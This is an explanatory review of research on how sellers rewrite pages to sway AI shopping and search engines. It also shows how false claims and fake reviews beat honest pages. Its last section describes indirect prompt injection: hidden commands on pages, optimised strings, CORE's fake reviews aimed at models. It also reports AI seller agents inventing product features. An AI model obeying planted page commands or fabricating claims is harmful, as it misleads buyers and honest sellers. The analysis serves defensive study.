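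Only three of 54 combinations of method and domain gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini. (The 54 assumes nine methods, but the published results list ten, which makes 60 combinations with the same three successes.) All three were in product recommendation, and none came from a strategy in the 2023 paper used alone. Putting a short structured summary at the top of the page moved the page up 0.36 places in retail and 0.24 in video games, and a rewrite combining many techniques moved it up 0.18 places in retail. No method helped with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 28 of the 30 product results were below zero. The significance test covered only gains, so it is unclear how many of those losses were more than chance.

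Although these averages are small, individual ranks often changed. In retail, the summary left the rank unchanged in 61.0% of cases, improved it in 26.2% and worsened it in 12.8%. A seller who tries it on one product and sees the rank jump therefore learns very little about how it would affect another product.

Moving the unedited page to the top of the context had a far larger effect:

| Change to a retail page (GPT-4o-mini) | Average gain in citation rank |
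|---|---|
| Add quotations | +0.06 |
| Add a summary at the top | +0.36 |
| Move the page to third in the context | +0.67 |
| Move the page to second | +1.78 |
| Move the page to first | +2.77 |

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2023 results to the choice of metric, and that must be part of the reason. If a quotation leads the engine to write forty words about the projector instead of twenty, the page's share rises even if the answer still mentions the projector second. They also read the older position-adjusted scores as implying no gain in rank. This is less convincing, because those scores rose as much as the plain word counts did, and a score that mixes length with position can't show whether rank improved. The two experiments also used different models and different kinds of page, and a quotation is less useful in a product description than in an essay on history.

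In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) used more recent models and much longer questions. They took requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods, had models rewrite them as questions to a shopping assistant, and paired each question with ten Amazon listings. They then had one listing in each set rewritten, and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked all ten before and after the change.

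The researchers first gave the rewriting model a single sentence asking it to make the description rank higher. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, the listing fell by an average of 0.03 places, a negligible change. They then tried fifteen more detailed prompts built on common advice. Four matched or slightly beat the one-sentence prompt, with the best raising the listing by 0.14 places, and eleven did worse. An authoritative tone lowered the listing by 1.4 places with GPT-5, and advertising language lowered it by between 1.2 and 2.3 places, depending on the model. A prompt asking for a short story, which they included because they expected it to fail, lowered the listing by more than four places.

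### Letting a program find the rewrite

If hand-written rules fail, a program can search for better ones. AutoGEO, presented in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), learns rules from what engines seem to prefer and has a model rewrite pages to fit them. Martinez gives its average improvement as 35.99%, with five retrieved documents in the context. FeatGEO, from *Think Before Writing* (2026), searches over abstract descriptions of a page and generates the page from the best ones instead of editing existing text, scoring both visibility and quality. *AgenticGEO* (2026) includes rewriting instructions that ask for quotations and citations but forbid inventing them, which would be hard for a model to follow with only the seller's page to work from.

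Bagga and colleagues used a simpler loop. A model reads how the current rewriting prompt performed on several engines, proposes a better prompt, and repeats this for twenty batches of a hundred listings. They ran the loop starting from each of their fifteen prompts and tested the results on five engines, two of which were not used in the loop. Of the 75 combinations of prompt and engine, 63 improved. The fifteen prompts also became similar, with instructions to use the words a buyer would use, make the text easy to scan, and keep the facts unchanged. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites from one of these prompts with the original listings and rated their faithfulness at 91 out of 100 on average.

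Automated rewriting repaired bad prompts, but the gains over leaving the listing alone were much smaller. After optimisation, 40 of the 75 combinations gained places and 35 lost them. With GPT-5 doing the ranking, the best of the fifteen prompts gained 0.11 places, with a standard error of at least 0.05. The best prompt across all five engines gained about 0.29 places on average. Giving the one-sentence prompt to a stronger writer did better, gaining 0.56 places when GPT-5 wrote the listing and 0.57 when Claude did. Most sellers can therefore probably get whatever benefit there is by asking a good chatbot to rewrite the listing and checking what it wrote. The result still depends on the engine doing the ranking, as Claude's rewrites gained 1.12 places with Llama 4 Maverick and lost 0.20 with GPT-5.

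### Making the engine find the page again

All of these product tests kept the rewritten page in the context. In SAGEO Arena, the end-to-end test from the previous section, the rewritten page had to be retrieved by the search again. Kim and colleagues tested all the strategies from the 2023 paper except keyword stuffing, eight in total, as well as a combination of the eight and AutoGEO.

When the rewrite changed only the body text, the page's chance of being in the top 20 search results fell from 58% to 53% on average. After a second model reordered the results, 84% of the pages were still in the top ten, which is what the answering model sees. All the pages had started in the top ten, so any edit would probably have caused part of this drop, as the previous section explained. The citation rate started at 50%, so it could have risen, but it mostly didn't. It fell to 47%, and AutoGEO did worst,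 at 39%.

Dividing each citation rate by the share of pages that still reached the model gives a rough estimate of how well a rewrite did once it was in the context:

| Version of the page | Reached the model | Cited, if it reached the model | Cited overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Body rewritten, average of ten strategies | 84% | 56% | 47% |
| Body rewritten by AutoGEO | 58% | 67% | 39% |
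| Titles, headings and other structural fields rewritten, average of ten | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Rewrite designed for each stage | 80% | 73% | 58% |

On these figures, AutoGEO does worst of all the rewriters at getting a page read by the model. It makes a page much less likely to be read, but much more likely to be cited if it is read, where it is among the best. Some of the 67% must be due to selection, since the pages that were still read after a clumsy rewrite were presumably the most relevant to begin with. Even so, the direction agrees with AutoGEO's gains in a fixed context.

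The size of the loss probably doesn't carry over to commercial engines. The search in this experiment used BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by the words it shares with the query and favours shorter texts. AutoGEO writes long pages, and other strategies replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines", so BM25 gave their pages lower scores. When Kim and colleagues switched to a search method that compares meanings, AutoGEO's presence in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's search matches pages to its queries by meaning, so this smaller drop may be closer to what a seller would face there.

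The better results for titles and headings need similar care because the index gave a title as much weight as a whole passage of text, which rewards putting keywords there. On live engines, Chen and Koudas found that matching titles helped for Gemini and Perplexity but not for ChatGPT. They found no reliable benefit from structured data.

Shopping was the only one of the nine domains where all ten strategies lowered the citation rate. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages already suit their readers and that rewriting makes them less like the casual tone of the questions. However, all ten strategies seem to have been compared with the same set of original answers to 300 queries. If those answers happened to cite the pages unusually often, every strategy would look bad, so I would not treat the results as ten separate findings against rewriting product pages.

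### How the results fit together

The experiments disagree much less when each result is matched to the stage it measured. The engine's search has to find the projector page before the page can influence an answer. At this stage, it matters whether the page covers the search query, which is often one the engine generated and not the buyer's. In the study by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had retrieved. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, compared with 2.8% for the properties of the pages.

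The engine then ranks the pages, and those near the top get a large advantage. Relevance brings a page into the context, moves it up, and makes it easier to use, which is one reason it does well in nearly every experiment. But it seems to affect which questions a page is considered for more than how often the page is chosen. When several pages competed for the same question, how closely a page matched the question explained only 0.6% of ChatGPT's choices and 2.8% of Gemini's. Adding the page's citations for other questions raised these figures to 5.5% and 5.8%, and adding its earlier record on the same question raised them to 19.2% and 25.6%. Chen and Koudas trace this record to the page's place in the engine's own search results.

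Style matters last, once the page is in the model's context and its position is settled. Aggarwal and colleagues measured this effect, and later work has not disproved it. The effect is small compared with that of position when the outcome is rank, and larger when the outcome is the number of words. A rewrite that helps at this stage can still hurt the page overall if it departs from the words or topics that got the page retrieved.

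Other sellers' decisions also affect the result, and almost all the figures so far come from experiments in which only one page changed.

### Five sellers with the same rewrite

Suppose five projector makers each have a page in the context, and that the pages are equally good, so each gets 20% of the answer. A rewrite multiplies a page's pull on the model by 1.5. The page's share is its own pull divided by the total for all five. With one rewriter, that is

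1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 27.3%

which is close to the best result of 2023. The example is invented, but the same sum shows what happens as the others follow.

| Sellers who rewrite | Share of each seller who rewrote | Share of each seller who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | – |

When all five sellers have rewritten their pages, each is back at 20% and has paid for the rewrite. But no seller can profitably stay out, because the last to rewrite goes from 14.3% to 20.0%. That gain of 5.7 points is not much less than the 7.3 points the first seller gained.

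Puerto and colleagues found this kind of congestion when they let one to ten sellers adopt the same method. For their two best methods, in retail and video games, the average gain per adopter shrank steadily and approached zero at full adoption. This was largely unavoidable, since a page can only move up a ranking if another moves down. They measured the gain against a market in which nobody had rewritten anything. The last seller who hasn't rewritten could still gain substantially by doing so, as in the example, so falling average gains are no reason to expect sellers to stop.

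Real sellers start from unequal positions, and the same rewrite may not help them equally. Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When every page added citations, the share of the answer going to the page Google had ranked fifth rose by 115.1%, while the first page's share fell by 30.3%. The changes across the five ranks average out to a gain of about 25%, even though the pages were still sharing one answer. A large percentage gain on a small share can be noise, but making all five pages more fluent or more authoritative changed the fifth page's share by only 2% and 6%, so the effect of adding citations is probably real. This suggests that small sellers could benefit even when everybody rewrites, but only if their pages are in the context, and a context of five pages leaves out most of them.

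Retrieval can leave sellers worse off than if none of them had rewritten their pages. Suppose each rewritten page has an 84% chance of staying in the context, the average in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and an unedited page from another seller replaces any page that drops out. A seller who rewrites alone still gains, with an average of 0.84 × 27.3 = 22.9% of the answer. If all five rewrite, each gets about 17.6%, less than the 20% they started with, and the remaining 12% goes to the sellers of the unedited pages.

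Buyers may do better or worse than the sellers in such a contest. They gain if the rewriting leads all five pages to state the noise level and price plainly, but lose if it only makes the pages longer. Bagga and colleagues let only one seller rewrite at a time, and they leave open whether widespread GEO would make listings more or less informative.

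## Testing whether true claims, reviews and complaints outweigh false ones

In the direct tests so far, a truthful page for a flawed product usually loses to an inflated one. This happens when the model has nothing else to read, and even when other pages in the context contradict the false claim. The experiments used fixed contexts and mostly mid-sized models, so the size of the effect on commercial engines is uncertain.

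### What it would take for honesty to win

A simple calculation shows why an engine that reads many reviews could catch a seller's false claim. Suppose that 30% of people who buy a humming projector mention the hum in their review, and that 2% of people who buy a silent one mention a hum by mistake (invented figures). Each review that mentions a hum then multiplies the odds that the motor hums by 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, and each review that doesn't mention it multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.98 = 0.714. Starting from even odds, ten reviews with two complaints give

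15² × 0.714⁸ ≈ 15 to 1

or a 94% chance that the motor hums. Two complaints out of ten should therefore be enough to sink the claim that it is silent.

This only works if the reviews are independent. If the seller adds twenty fake reviews that never mention noise, and the engine counts each as a separate buyer, the chance drops from 94% to about 2%. The engine also has to retrieve the complaints, because four reviews with no complaint among them would leave the chance at 21%. The model then has to weigh the evidence, because just matching the buyer's words would favour the false page.

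Complaints from ordinary buyers may be a small part of what engines read. Wen, Liu and colleagues (*SafeGEO*, 2026) collected 21,513 documents that ChatGPT's shopping-research tool had opened for 600 shopping requests. Vendors owned 32.3% of them and retailers 20.6%. Community discussions made up only 4.8% and collections of user reviews 4.7%, even though the researchers had asked the tool to consult reviews and discussions. The tool did find outside opinions, since 30.5% of the documents came from independent publications, and some retailer pages probably contain customer reviews too.

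### When the model sees only the listings

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four language models act as shoppers and choose between two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. With a single invented feature, Gemma 3 chose the padded listing 80% of the time, and it chose that listing more often as the researchers added more invented features. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at least 95% of the time, and Llama 3.3 almost always did.

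The shoppers saw no reviews and had to pick the best value from the listed features and price. A careful person with the same two listings would probably make the same choice. The experiment therefore shows how much a seller gains by lying when nothing contradicts the lie, which may be the usual situation for a projector with few reviews.

### When other pages contradict the seller

Wen and colleagues come closest to a direct test with contrary evidence. They wrote 100 requests for each of six kinds of product, including baby monitors, office chairs and carry-on backpacks. For each request, they picked three products that were not the best answer and had GPT-5.5 write a ten-line seller's page for each product. The truthful version admitted the product's main flaw. The other 22 versions used different kinds of manipulation.

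The tested models read 22 documents per request and ranked the products. Often another document contradicted the manipulated page, for example a pricing table showing that the cheapest plan lacked a feature. In other cases, evidence for the required feature was simply missing or unclear. The researchers replaced all product names with invented ones so the models could not rely on a brand's reputation.

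The flawed product reached the top three in 3.4% to 12.7% of cases with the truthful page, depending on the model, and in 72.6% to 90.9% with the eight manipulated versions meant to resemble real seller pages. The truthfulness effect, measured by top-three placements, was therefore between −68 and −78 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four models, was only slightly more resistant than the others.

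These averages cover several kinds of manipulation. The separate results for the other three models help show how much of the effect came from lying. The "promotional" pages in the table add quick-answer formatting and vague references to benchmarks or ratings.

| Seller's page | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, admits the flaw | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Plain, denies the flaw | 44.8% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
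| Plain, leaves the flaw out | 68.9% | 55.3% | 80.4% |
| Promotional, admits the flaw | 80.7% | 78.9% | 89.8% |
| Promotional, denies the flaw | 75.4% | 76.1% | 84.2% |
| Promotional, leaves the flaw out | 84.0% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

On a plain page, denying the flaw instead of admitting it raised the product's chances by 41 to 61 points. Honesty about the flaw hardly mattered on a promotional page, where denying the flaw lowered the product's chances by 3 to 6 points and leaving it out raised them by 2 to 3.

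This comparison assumes the rewriting model followed the researchers' template, which let it change the line about the flaw only in versions meant to deny or omit the flaw. Their one complete example changes several other lines that should have stayed fixed, so some pages counted as admitting the flaw may not have done so. The wording of each version also mattered a great deal. Two versions each combined all seven manipulation techniques, but one put the flawed product in Gemma's top three in 29.8% of cases and the other in 79.7%.

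The truthful page is also unusually modest, introducing the product as one candidate among several, which few honest sellers would do. The drop of 68 to 78 points therefore measures the combined effect of truth and poor salesmanship. An honest seller could presumably recover part of the loss by writing a livelier page. That would hurt buyers for whom the product is wrong, because the disclosure would no longer keep it out of the recommendations.

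In one example, the buyer needed a compartment for a 16-inch laptop, and the backpack's sleeve was either smaller or of unstated size. With the truthful page, Gemma ranked the backpack 20th and gave the sleeve as the reason for rejecting it. With the promotional page, Gemma ranked it first and cited two lines that called it a good match but gave no size.

The models often recommended a product even after identifying its flaw. Gemma ranked flawed products in the top three 58.6% of the time when it identified the flaw and 92.8% when it did not. DeepSeek cited 68.3% of the contradicting evidence but still recommended most of the flawed products. Asking the models to list the evidence for and against each product before ranking lowered the rate from 78.3% to 39.1% with Qwen and from 90.9% to 73.2% with Devstral. The models can therefore weigh evidence better than they do by default, but not well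 enough to remove the incentive to lie.

More sources also seemed to help. When the context had only five documents, DeepSeek put the flawed product in its top three 99.3% of the time. This fits the idea that having more sources exposes false claims, although the smaller context may also have contained less about competing products.

Manipulation mostly lowered the rank of better products from honest makers instead of removing them from the recommendations. At least one of the best products stayed in Gemma's top three in 67.9% of cases under manipulation, compared with 71.2% with truthful pages. But the first-place product broke one of the buyer's stated requirements in 75.6% of cases, up from 16.9%. Buyers could therefore often still find a good product if they read all three recommendations instead of taking the first.

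Nearly all the promoted products (97.4%) broke at least one requirement, so a truthful page about one should rarely have led to a recommendation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an honest page helps a good product. It may also overstate the effect for famous brands, since the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues found that retrieved text affected well-known brands less than obscure ones.

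The labels behind these results are imperfect. Two people checked 60 of the cases and agreed with each other on 76.7% of judgments about whether a product met a requirement. GPT-5.5, which made the original labels, agreed with them about as often. Labeling errors affect the top-three rates much less than the count of broken requirements, because the same product appears in both halves of each comparison.

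### Summaries of customer reviews

Many shopping sites now show an AI summary above the customer reviews. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested these summaries, so their results don't show how often one omits a complaint or repeats a fake review. The nearest evidence is that models comparing products often overlooked a disqualifying fact in their input. Models may do better or worse at summarizing reviews, because that task involves describing one product rather than ranking several.

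A tester could take 100 real reviews of a humming projector, vary the number that mention the hum from none to 20, and record when the summary starts to mention it. A second run would replace some of the reviews that don't mention the hum with fake praise. The tester could also include a rare but serious complaint, such as overheating, because a summary that reports only the most common themes could describe the reviews accurately but omit what a buyer most needs to know.

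Filtering out fake reviews first would help, but they may be hard to identify from their text. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and told OpenAI's o1 model to write 25 more that imitated the length, tone and spelling mistakes of real reviews. When 288 British adults sorted all 50 into real and fake, they were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing.

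Seven language models scored between 35.6% and 50.0% on the same reviews. With only 50 reviews, the standard error from chance is about seven percentage points, so most of these scores are indistinguishable from guessing. However, the models called nearly everything real, so together they identified only about 9% of the fakes, compared with 35.8% for the participants. The o1 model identified about 1% of the reviews it had written itself.

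People and models also made different mistakes. People distrusted glowing reviews, which made them better at spotting fake praise and worse at recognising real enthusiasm. They were especially likely to believe fake negative reviews. The models tended to trust long and detailed reviews, which a manipulator can easily produce.

The models in this study date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A shopping site can also use information that neither group had, such as whether the reviewer bought the product and how many reviews the account posted that day. An answer engine reading a forum thread usually has only the text, so it probably shouldn't count twenty favourable posts as twenty independent buyers.

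### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A true claim can also get lost when the model writes its answer. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of AI Overview claims were unsupported. In 4.1% of all claims, the cited page contradicted or conflicted with the Overview. In another 7.0% (the figures are rounded), the text that the researchers could retrieve didn't address the claim. The first kind of error is worse for an honest seller, whose page might say that a motor hums while the Overview cites that page to claim the motor is silent.

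*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a much worse result for medical questions. Its automated checker could assess 12,175 cited statements from 3,474 AI Overviews and found support for only 47.1% of those statements. Of all the statements in these Overviews, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. The two audits used different questions, checkers and ways of dividing answers into claims, so the gap doesn't show that Google handles medicine less carefully than other topics. Neither audit was designed to measure the error rate for product claims.

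An engine could get a perfect score without rewarding honesty. If the maker of the humming projector writes that the motor is silent, and the Overview repeats this with a link to the maker's page, the claim counts as supported. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of sources was largely unrelated to how accurately Overviews reported them. Better citation would protect honest sellers from being misquoted, but Overviews would also repeat dishonest sellers' claims to buyers just as accurately.

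### Honest sellers nobody has heard of

An honest claim doesn't help a seller if AI models never mention the product. In *The Discovery Gap*, Sharma (2026) tested for this problem with 112 startups that had done well in 2025 on Product Hunt, a site where users vote on new products. For each startup, he asked two models three questions that named the product and seven that asked for recommendations in its category.

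| | ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini, no web search) | Perplexity (with web search) |
|---|---|---|
| Product appears when the question names it | 99.4% | 94.3% |
| Product appears when the question names only the category | 3.32% | 8.29% |
| Startups that ever appeared in answers to category questions | 6 of 112 | 31 of 112 |

The first row is weak evidence that the models had information about the products. Sharma counted a success whenever the product's name appeared in the answer, so "I'm not familiar with [product name]" would count. He also explains that this version of ChatGPT could not have information about products launched after its training ended, which makes a recognition rate of 99.4% hard to believe.

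The second row is more reliable but needs a baseline. If a category has 100 suitable products and each answer names five, the average product appears in 5% of answers even if the engine is fair, so rates of 3% and 8% don't prove bias against newcomers. The concentration in the third row is more worrying for a new seller, since 106 of the 112 startups never appeared in ChatGPT's recommendations.

Sharma found no relationship between these appearances and a score for how closely each startup's website followed GEO advice. On Perplexity, startups appeared more often when more websites linked to them (a correlation of 0.32) and when Reddit users mentioned them more (0.40, after he removed 52 products whose names were too common to search for). A good product may earn links, mentions and recommendations without any of these causing the others. Martinez also cautions that the figures come from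 a single preprint with two models.

If outside mentions do help, an honest newcomer has to wait for real customers to write them, while a dishonest one can write them itself. The study shows how hard it is for startups to be discovered, but it didn't measure whether any of their claims were true, so it can't show whether honesty makes discovery harder.

### Making complaints cost the seller something

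A marketplace can also try to make lying unprofitable, which doesn't require the model to spot the lie. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty) for marketplaces where AI agents write the listings. The platform never checks whether a claim is true. It only observes how often customers complain, and it lowers the seller's reputation by

penalty = c × (1 + λ × r) × max(0, D − τ)

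Here r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, shown to the seller as zero to five stars, and D is the share of sales that lead to complaints. The platform ignores complaints up to the tolerance τ, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. In the simulation about 5% of them do, and the tolerance is 1.5 times that, or 7.5%. The constant c sets the overall strength.

The λ term makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less, so fewer misled buyers complain. With their λ of about 3.6, a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect rating. The platform can estimate the tolerance from the complaint rates of the sellers that look most honest, but it has to assume a value for λ.

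Suppose two projector makers start with five stars. The honest one admits the hum, sells 100 projectors per round and gets complaints on 5% of sales, so it never pays a penalty. The other claims to be silent, which raises its sales by 20% at any given reputation, but 15% of its sales lead to complaints. With c = 0.5, sales proportional to reputation, and a tenth of any lost reputation returning each round (all invented except the tolerance and λ), the first penalty is

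0.5 × (1 + 3.6 × 1) × (0.15 − 0.075) = 0.1725

or almost a full star. The next rounds go as follows:

| Round | Liar's rating | Liar's sales | Honest seller's sales | Liar's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 stars | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| 2 | 4.1 stars | 99 | 100 | +19 |
| 3 | 3.5 stars | 83 | 100 | +3 |
| 4 | 3.0 stars | 71 | 100 | −26 |

Honesty is the better choice for a seller who plans to stay for at least four rounds, but one who can close after the third and reopen under a new name still profits from lying. Honesty would become the better choice sooner if complaints followed sales more quickly or the penalty were stronger.

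The tolerance matters because a simple penalty of c × D would punish the honest seller too. With the same settings, its 5% of mistaken complaints would eventually hold its rating at 3.75 stars. In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP and between 89% and 96% under the other penalties Yang and colleagues tried.

The AI sellers responded to the penalty less well than the table suggests. Even when told to be honest, they invented 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure, and the penalty alone barely changed their behaviour. They became much more honest only when they also received a note that their reputation and sales had fallen after their last change to the listing. With a lasting version of this note, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A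 marketplace could show sellers such a note but couldn't make their agents act on it.

CARP also needs a complaint rate that rises clearly when sellers lie. Let m be the margin above the normal rate of mistaken complaints, here 0.5. A calculating seller can then invent a share of its added claims equal to

m × mistaken complaint rate ÷ (complaint rate among misled buyers − mistaken complaint rate)

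without ever paying a penalty. If 5% of satisfied buyers and 30% of misled ones complain, the share is 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.25 = 10%. If 20% of satisfied buyers complain, it is 0.5 × 0.20 / 0.10 = 100%, and the seller can invent everything. A platform that simply raised its tolerance to cope with more mistaken complaints would thus make lying easier.

Rivals could also file false complaints, which Yang and colleagues didn't test. In the projector example, a competitor who adds complaints on 10% of the honest maker's sales raises its complaint rate from 5% to 15%. The honest maker then loses as much reputation as the liar did, but without the extra sales from lying. It sells about 312 projectors over four rounds instead of 400. Because of the λ term, this attack does the most damage to the sellers with the best ratings. Reading the complaints more carefully may not help much, given how readily people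 in Meng and colleagues' study believed fake negative reviews. Accepting complaints only from verified buyers would at least force the rival to buy a projector for every false complaint, or about one in ten of those the honest maker sells.

A penalty like this would be harder for an answer engine to use than for a marketplace. Amazon knows how many projectors a seller has sold and how many buyers complained. An answer engine that finds forty complaints on the open web usually lacks the sales figures to show whether they come from a hundred sales or a hundred thousand, so it can't calculate D. Its operator could ask marketplaces and consumer organisations for complaint rates, but the small sellers whose claims are hardest to check would often have too few sales for the rate to be reliable.

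## Testing text addressed to the model instead of the reader

A seller can also put instructions for the model on a page. The projector page might look normal in a browser but contain hidden text instructing the model to recommend this projector. If the instruction works, the recommendation no longer depends on whether the motor hums or how many complaints are in the engine's sources.

### How a web page can give a model orders

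A language model receives the operator's instructions, the buyer's question and the retrieved pages as one sequence of text, and it predicts each word of the answer from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and ends, but the model learns what the marks mean only through training, and no fixed rule stops it from acting on a sentence in a retrieved page. Training also rewards models for following instructions, so a sentence on a web page that reads like an instruction can influence the answer as if the operator had written it.

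Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction reaches the model through retrieved content rather than the chat box. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) compares it to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally strict separation.

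Some of this text consists of plain commands in ordinary language, which anyone who found them would understand. The rest consists of machine-optimised strings, which may look like nonsense. A program produces such a string by repeatedly changing a piece of text to minimise

L = −log p(wanted answer | question, retrieved pages)

where p is the model's probability of giving the answer the seller wants. Raising p from 1% to 50% lowers L from 4.6 to 0.7. To work out efficiently which changes lower L, the program needs the model's internal values. Sellers have these for open models but not for ChatGPT or Gemini, so they would have to optimise the string on a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

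### The first product tests, in 2024

Nestaas and colleagues attribute an earlier attack on Bing's chatbot to Greshake and colleagues. That attack worked only when the user had the malicious page open beside the chatbot. In 2024, three groups studied the more worrying case in which a buyer just asks for a product.

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju used optimised strings to move a product up a model's recommendations. They had full access to the model's internals and did not test a commercial search engine. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues collected real consumer-product websites and studied how injected text changes the order in which an engine refers to its sources.

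Nestaas and colleagues tested two commercial products, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own website and hid commands in some of them. When Bing had to choose between their invented camera and models from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, it recommended the invented one in 34.0% of trials without a command and 59.4% with one. With the hidden command, Bing therefore recommended the invented camera about as often as the real ones, which it recommended in 57.9% of trials.

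Some of this gain can come directly from competitors. In a test with two invented cameras, Bing always recommended both when neither page contained a command. When one page did, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, whose page had not changed. An honest projector maker could lose sales this way and find nothing wrong with its own page.

A command on one website could also promote a product on another. On Bing, this worked in at most 25% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% when the command was on the product's own page. It worked considerably more often on Perplexity. In 80% of the successful cases on Bing, the answer didn't mention the page that contained the command. An investigator who checks only the recommended seller's site, or only the cited pages, would therefore miss most of these attacks. Commands on other websites worked best when their page came last in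 the context, whereas ordinary product pages do better near the top.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers told the engine to look at their own website, which no ordinary buyer would do. As a partial check, they added a claim to their laboratory's GitHub page that it was the most reliable source about the laboratory. The page already ranked high in searches for the laboratory. When the researchers asked about the laboratory without naming a site, Perplexity and GPT-4o repeated the claim. This is evidence that injection can work in a normal search, but far fewer pages compete for such a question than for "best camera". The experiments also tested products as they were in early 2024. Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem that March, and Microsoft replied that it was building further protections.

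Some of their text contained no instruction. In some cases, addressing the chatbot and praising the product was enough. They concluded that a defence against injected commands might not stop sellers from manipulating a model's preferences, and the later results mostly support this.

### When every seller does it

Hidden commands can leave every seller worse off, whereas the five projector makers in the earlier example all rewrote their pages and each kept its 20% share. Nestaas and colleagues had four listings compete and varied how many contained a command. Adding a command helped a seller no matter how many others already had one. But when all four had one, the engine recommended each of them less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after reading several commands.

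As an invented example, suppose four sellers each get 25% of the recommendations when none of them puts commands to the model in its text. If all four do and the engine refuses to answer 40% of the time, each gets 15%. A seller that then removes its command might fall to 5%, so no seller wants to stop first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and buyers also lose because 40% of their questions go unanswered.

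### CORE and the product in last place

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest success rates in the field for a method called CORE. Its benchmark has 15 categories of 200 products, each with ten results from Amazon's search. The researchers added text to the last product in each list and had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 rank all ten. The best strategy moved the last product to first place in 80.3% of cases on average. Without the added text, it never came first, because the models mostly kept the order they were given.

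CORE uses optimised strings and two kinds of readable prose, one imitating a buyer's reasoning about the options and the other a customer's review. A program revises the prose based on how the tested model ranks the product. The researchers also re-tested older methods, including StealthRank (Tang and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to keep optimised text readable. The rankings in the table are for home and kitchen products, and the last column comes from a separate study with 20 people.

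| Text added to the last product | Came first (range over four models) | People suspected manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.0% |
| CORE, optimised string | 30.5–34.0% | 98.5% |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | 30.0–33.5% | – |
| Pfrommer and colleagues' method | 29.5–34.5% | – |
| StealthRank | 38.5–43.5% | – |
| CORE, imitated reasoning | 77.0–83.5% | 62.1% |
| CORE, imitated review | 78.5–83.5% | 18.4% |

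The readable prose did about twice as well as the older methods, but the comparison favours it. Jin and colleagues generated the older methods' text with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and then tested it on the four larger ones, whereas CORE's prose was developed using feedback from the model being tested. A tester repeating this should also score the finished text in fresh runs, because a program that stops at the first good ranking will sometimes have reached it by chance.

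A simple filter based on perplexity, here a measure of how poorly the older model GPT-2 predicts a text, could catch the strings but would probably miss the imitated reviews. Perplexity was about 30 for the original descriptions, about 32 for the imitated reviews and about 1,500 for the strings. The reviews describe purchases that never happened, so this is a fake-review attack aimed at a model, and it needs no commands or hidden text.

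CORE shows that text can overcome a very bad position in the context. Jin and colleagues describe the disadvantage with

log P(product in position k comes first) = f(text, question) − λk + c

where f is the appeal of the text to the model, λ is the penalty for each place further down, and c is a constant. If λ were 0.5 (an invented value), a product in tenth place would be e^4.5, or about 90, times less likely to come first than one with the same appeal at the top. The added text would have to raise f by 4.5 to cancel that, but only by 1 for a product in third place. In this respect the test was harder than what many sellers would face.

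In other respects the test was much easier than live search. The models did no searching, so the product was always on the list and the added text could not push it off. Such losses were common when Kim and colleagues made pages compete for retrieval again. The nine competing listings also stayed unchanged. When Jin and colleagues gave each of three competing products a different kind of CORE text, list position mattered again. In five of the six possible orders, the earlier of the two readable texts won in 62% to 75% of trials. The 80% is therefore a success rate for one dishonest seller among nine passive ones, on models that their developers have since replaced, and does not estimate how often a seller could reach first place in ChatGPT.

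### Hidden text on 2026 models

The best recent evidence on hidden text comes from SearchGEO, a test by Chen and colleagues that plants false pages among an agent's search results. They hid text in the top result for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer IT, and tested 13 models. In one version the text was a command to the model to recommend the target, and in the other it was false evidence for the target, written in the third person. The visible page and the hiding place were the same in both versions, so any systematic difference in the results must come from the wording.

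| Model | Hidden command succeeded | Hidden false "fact" succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 44 | 8 of 44 |
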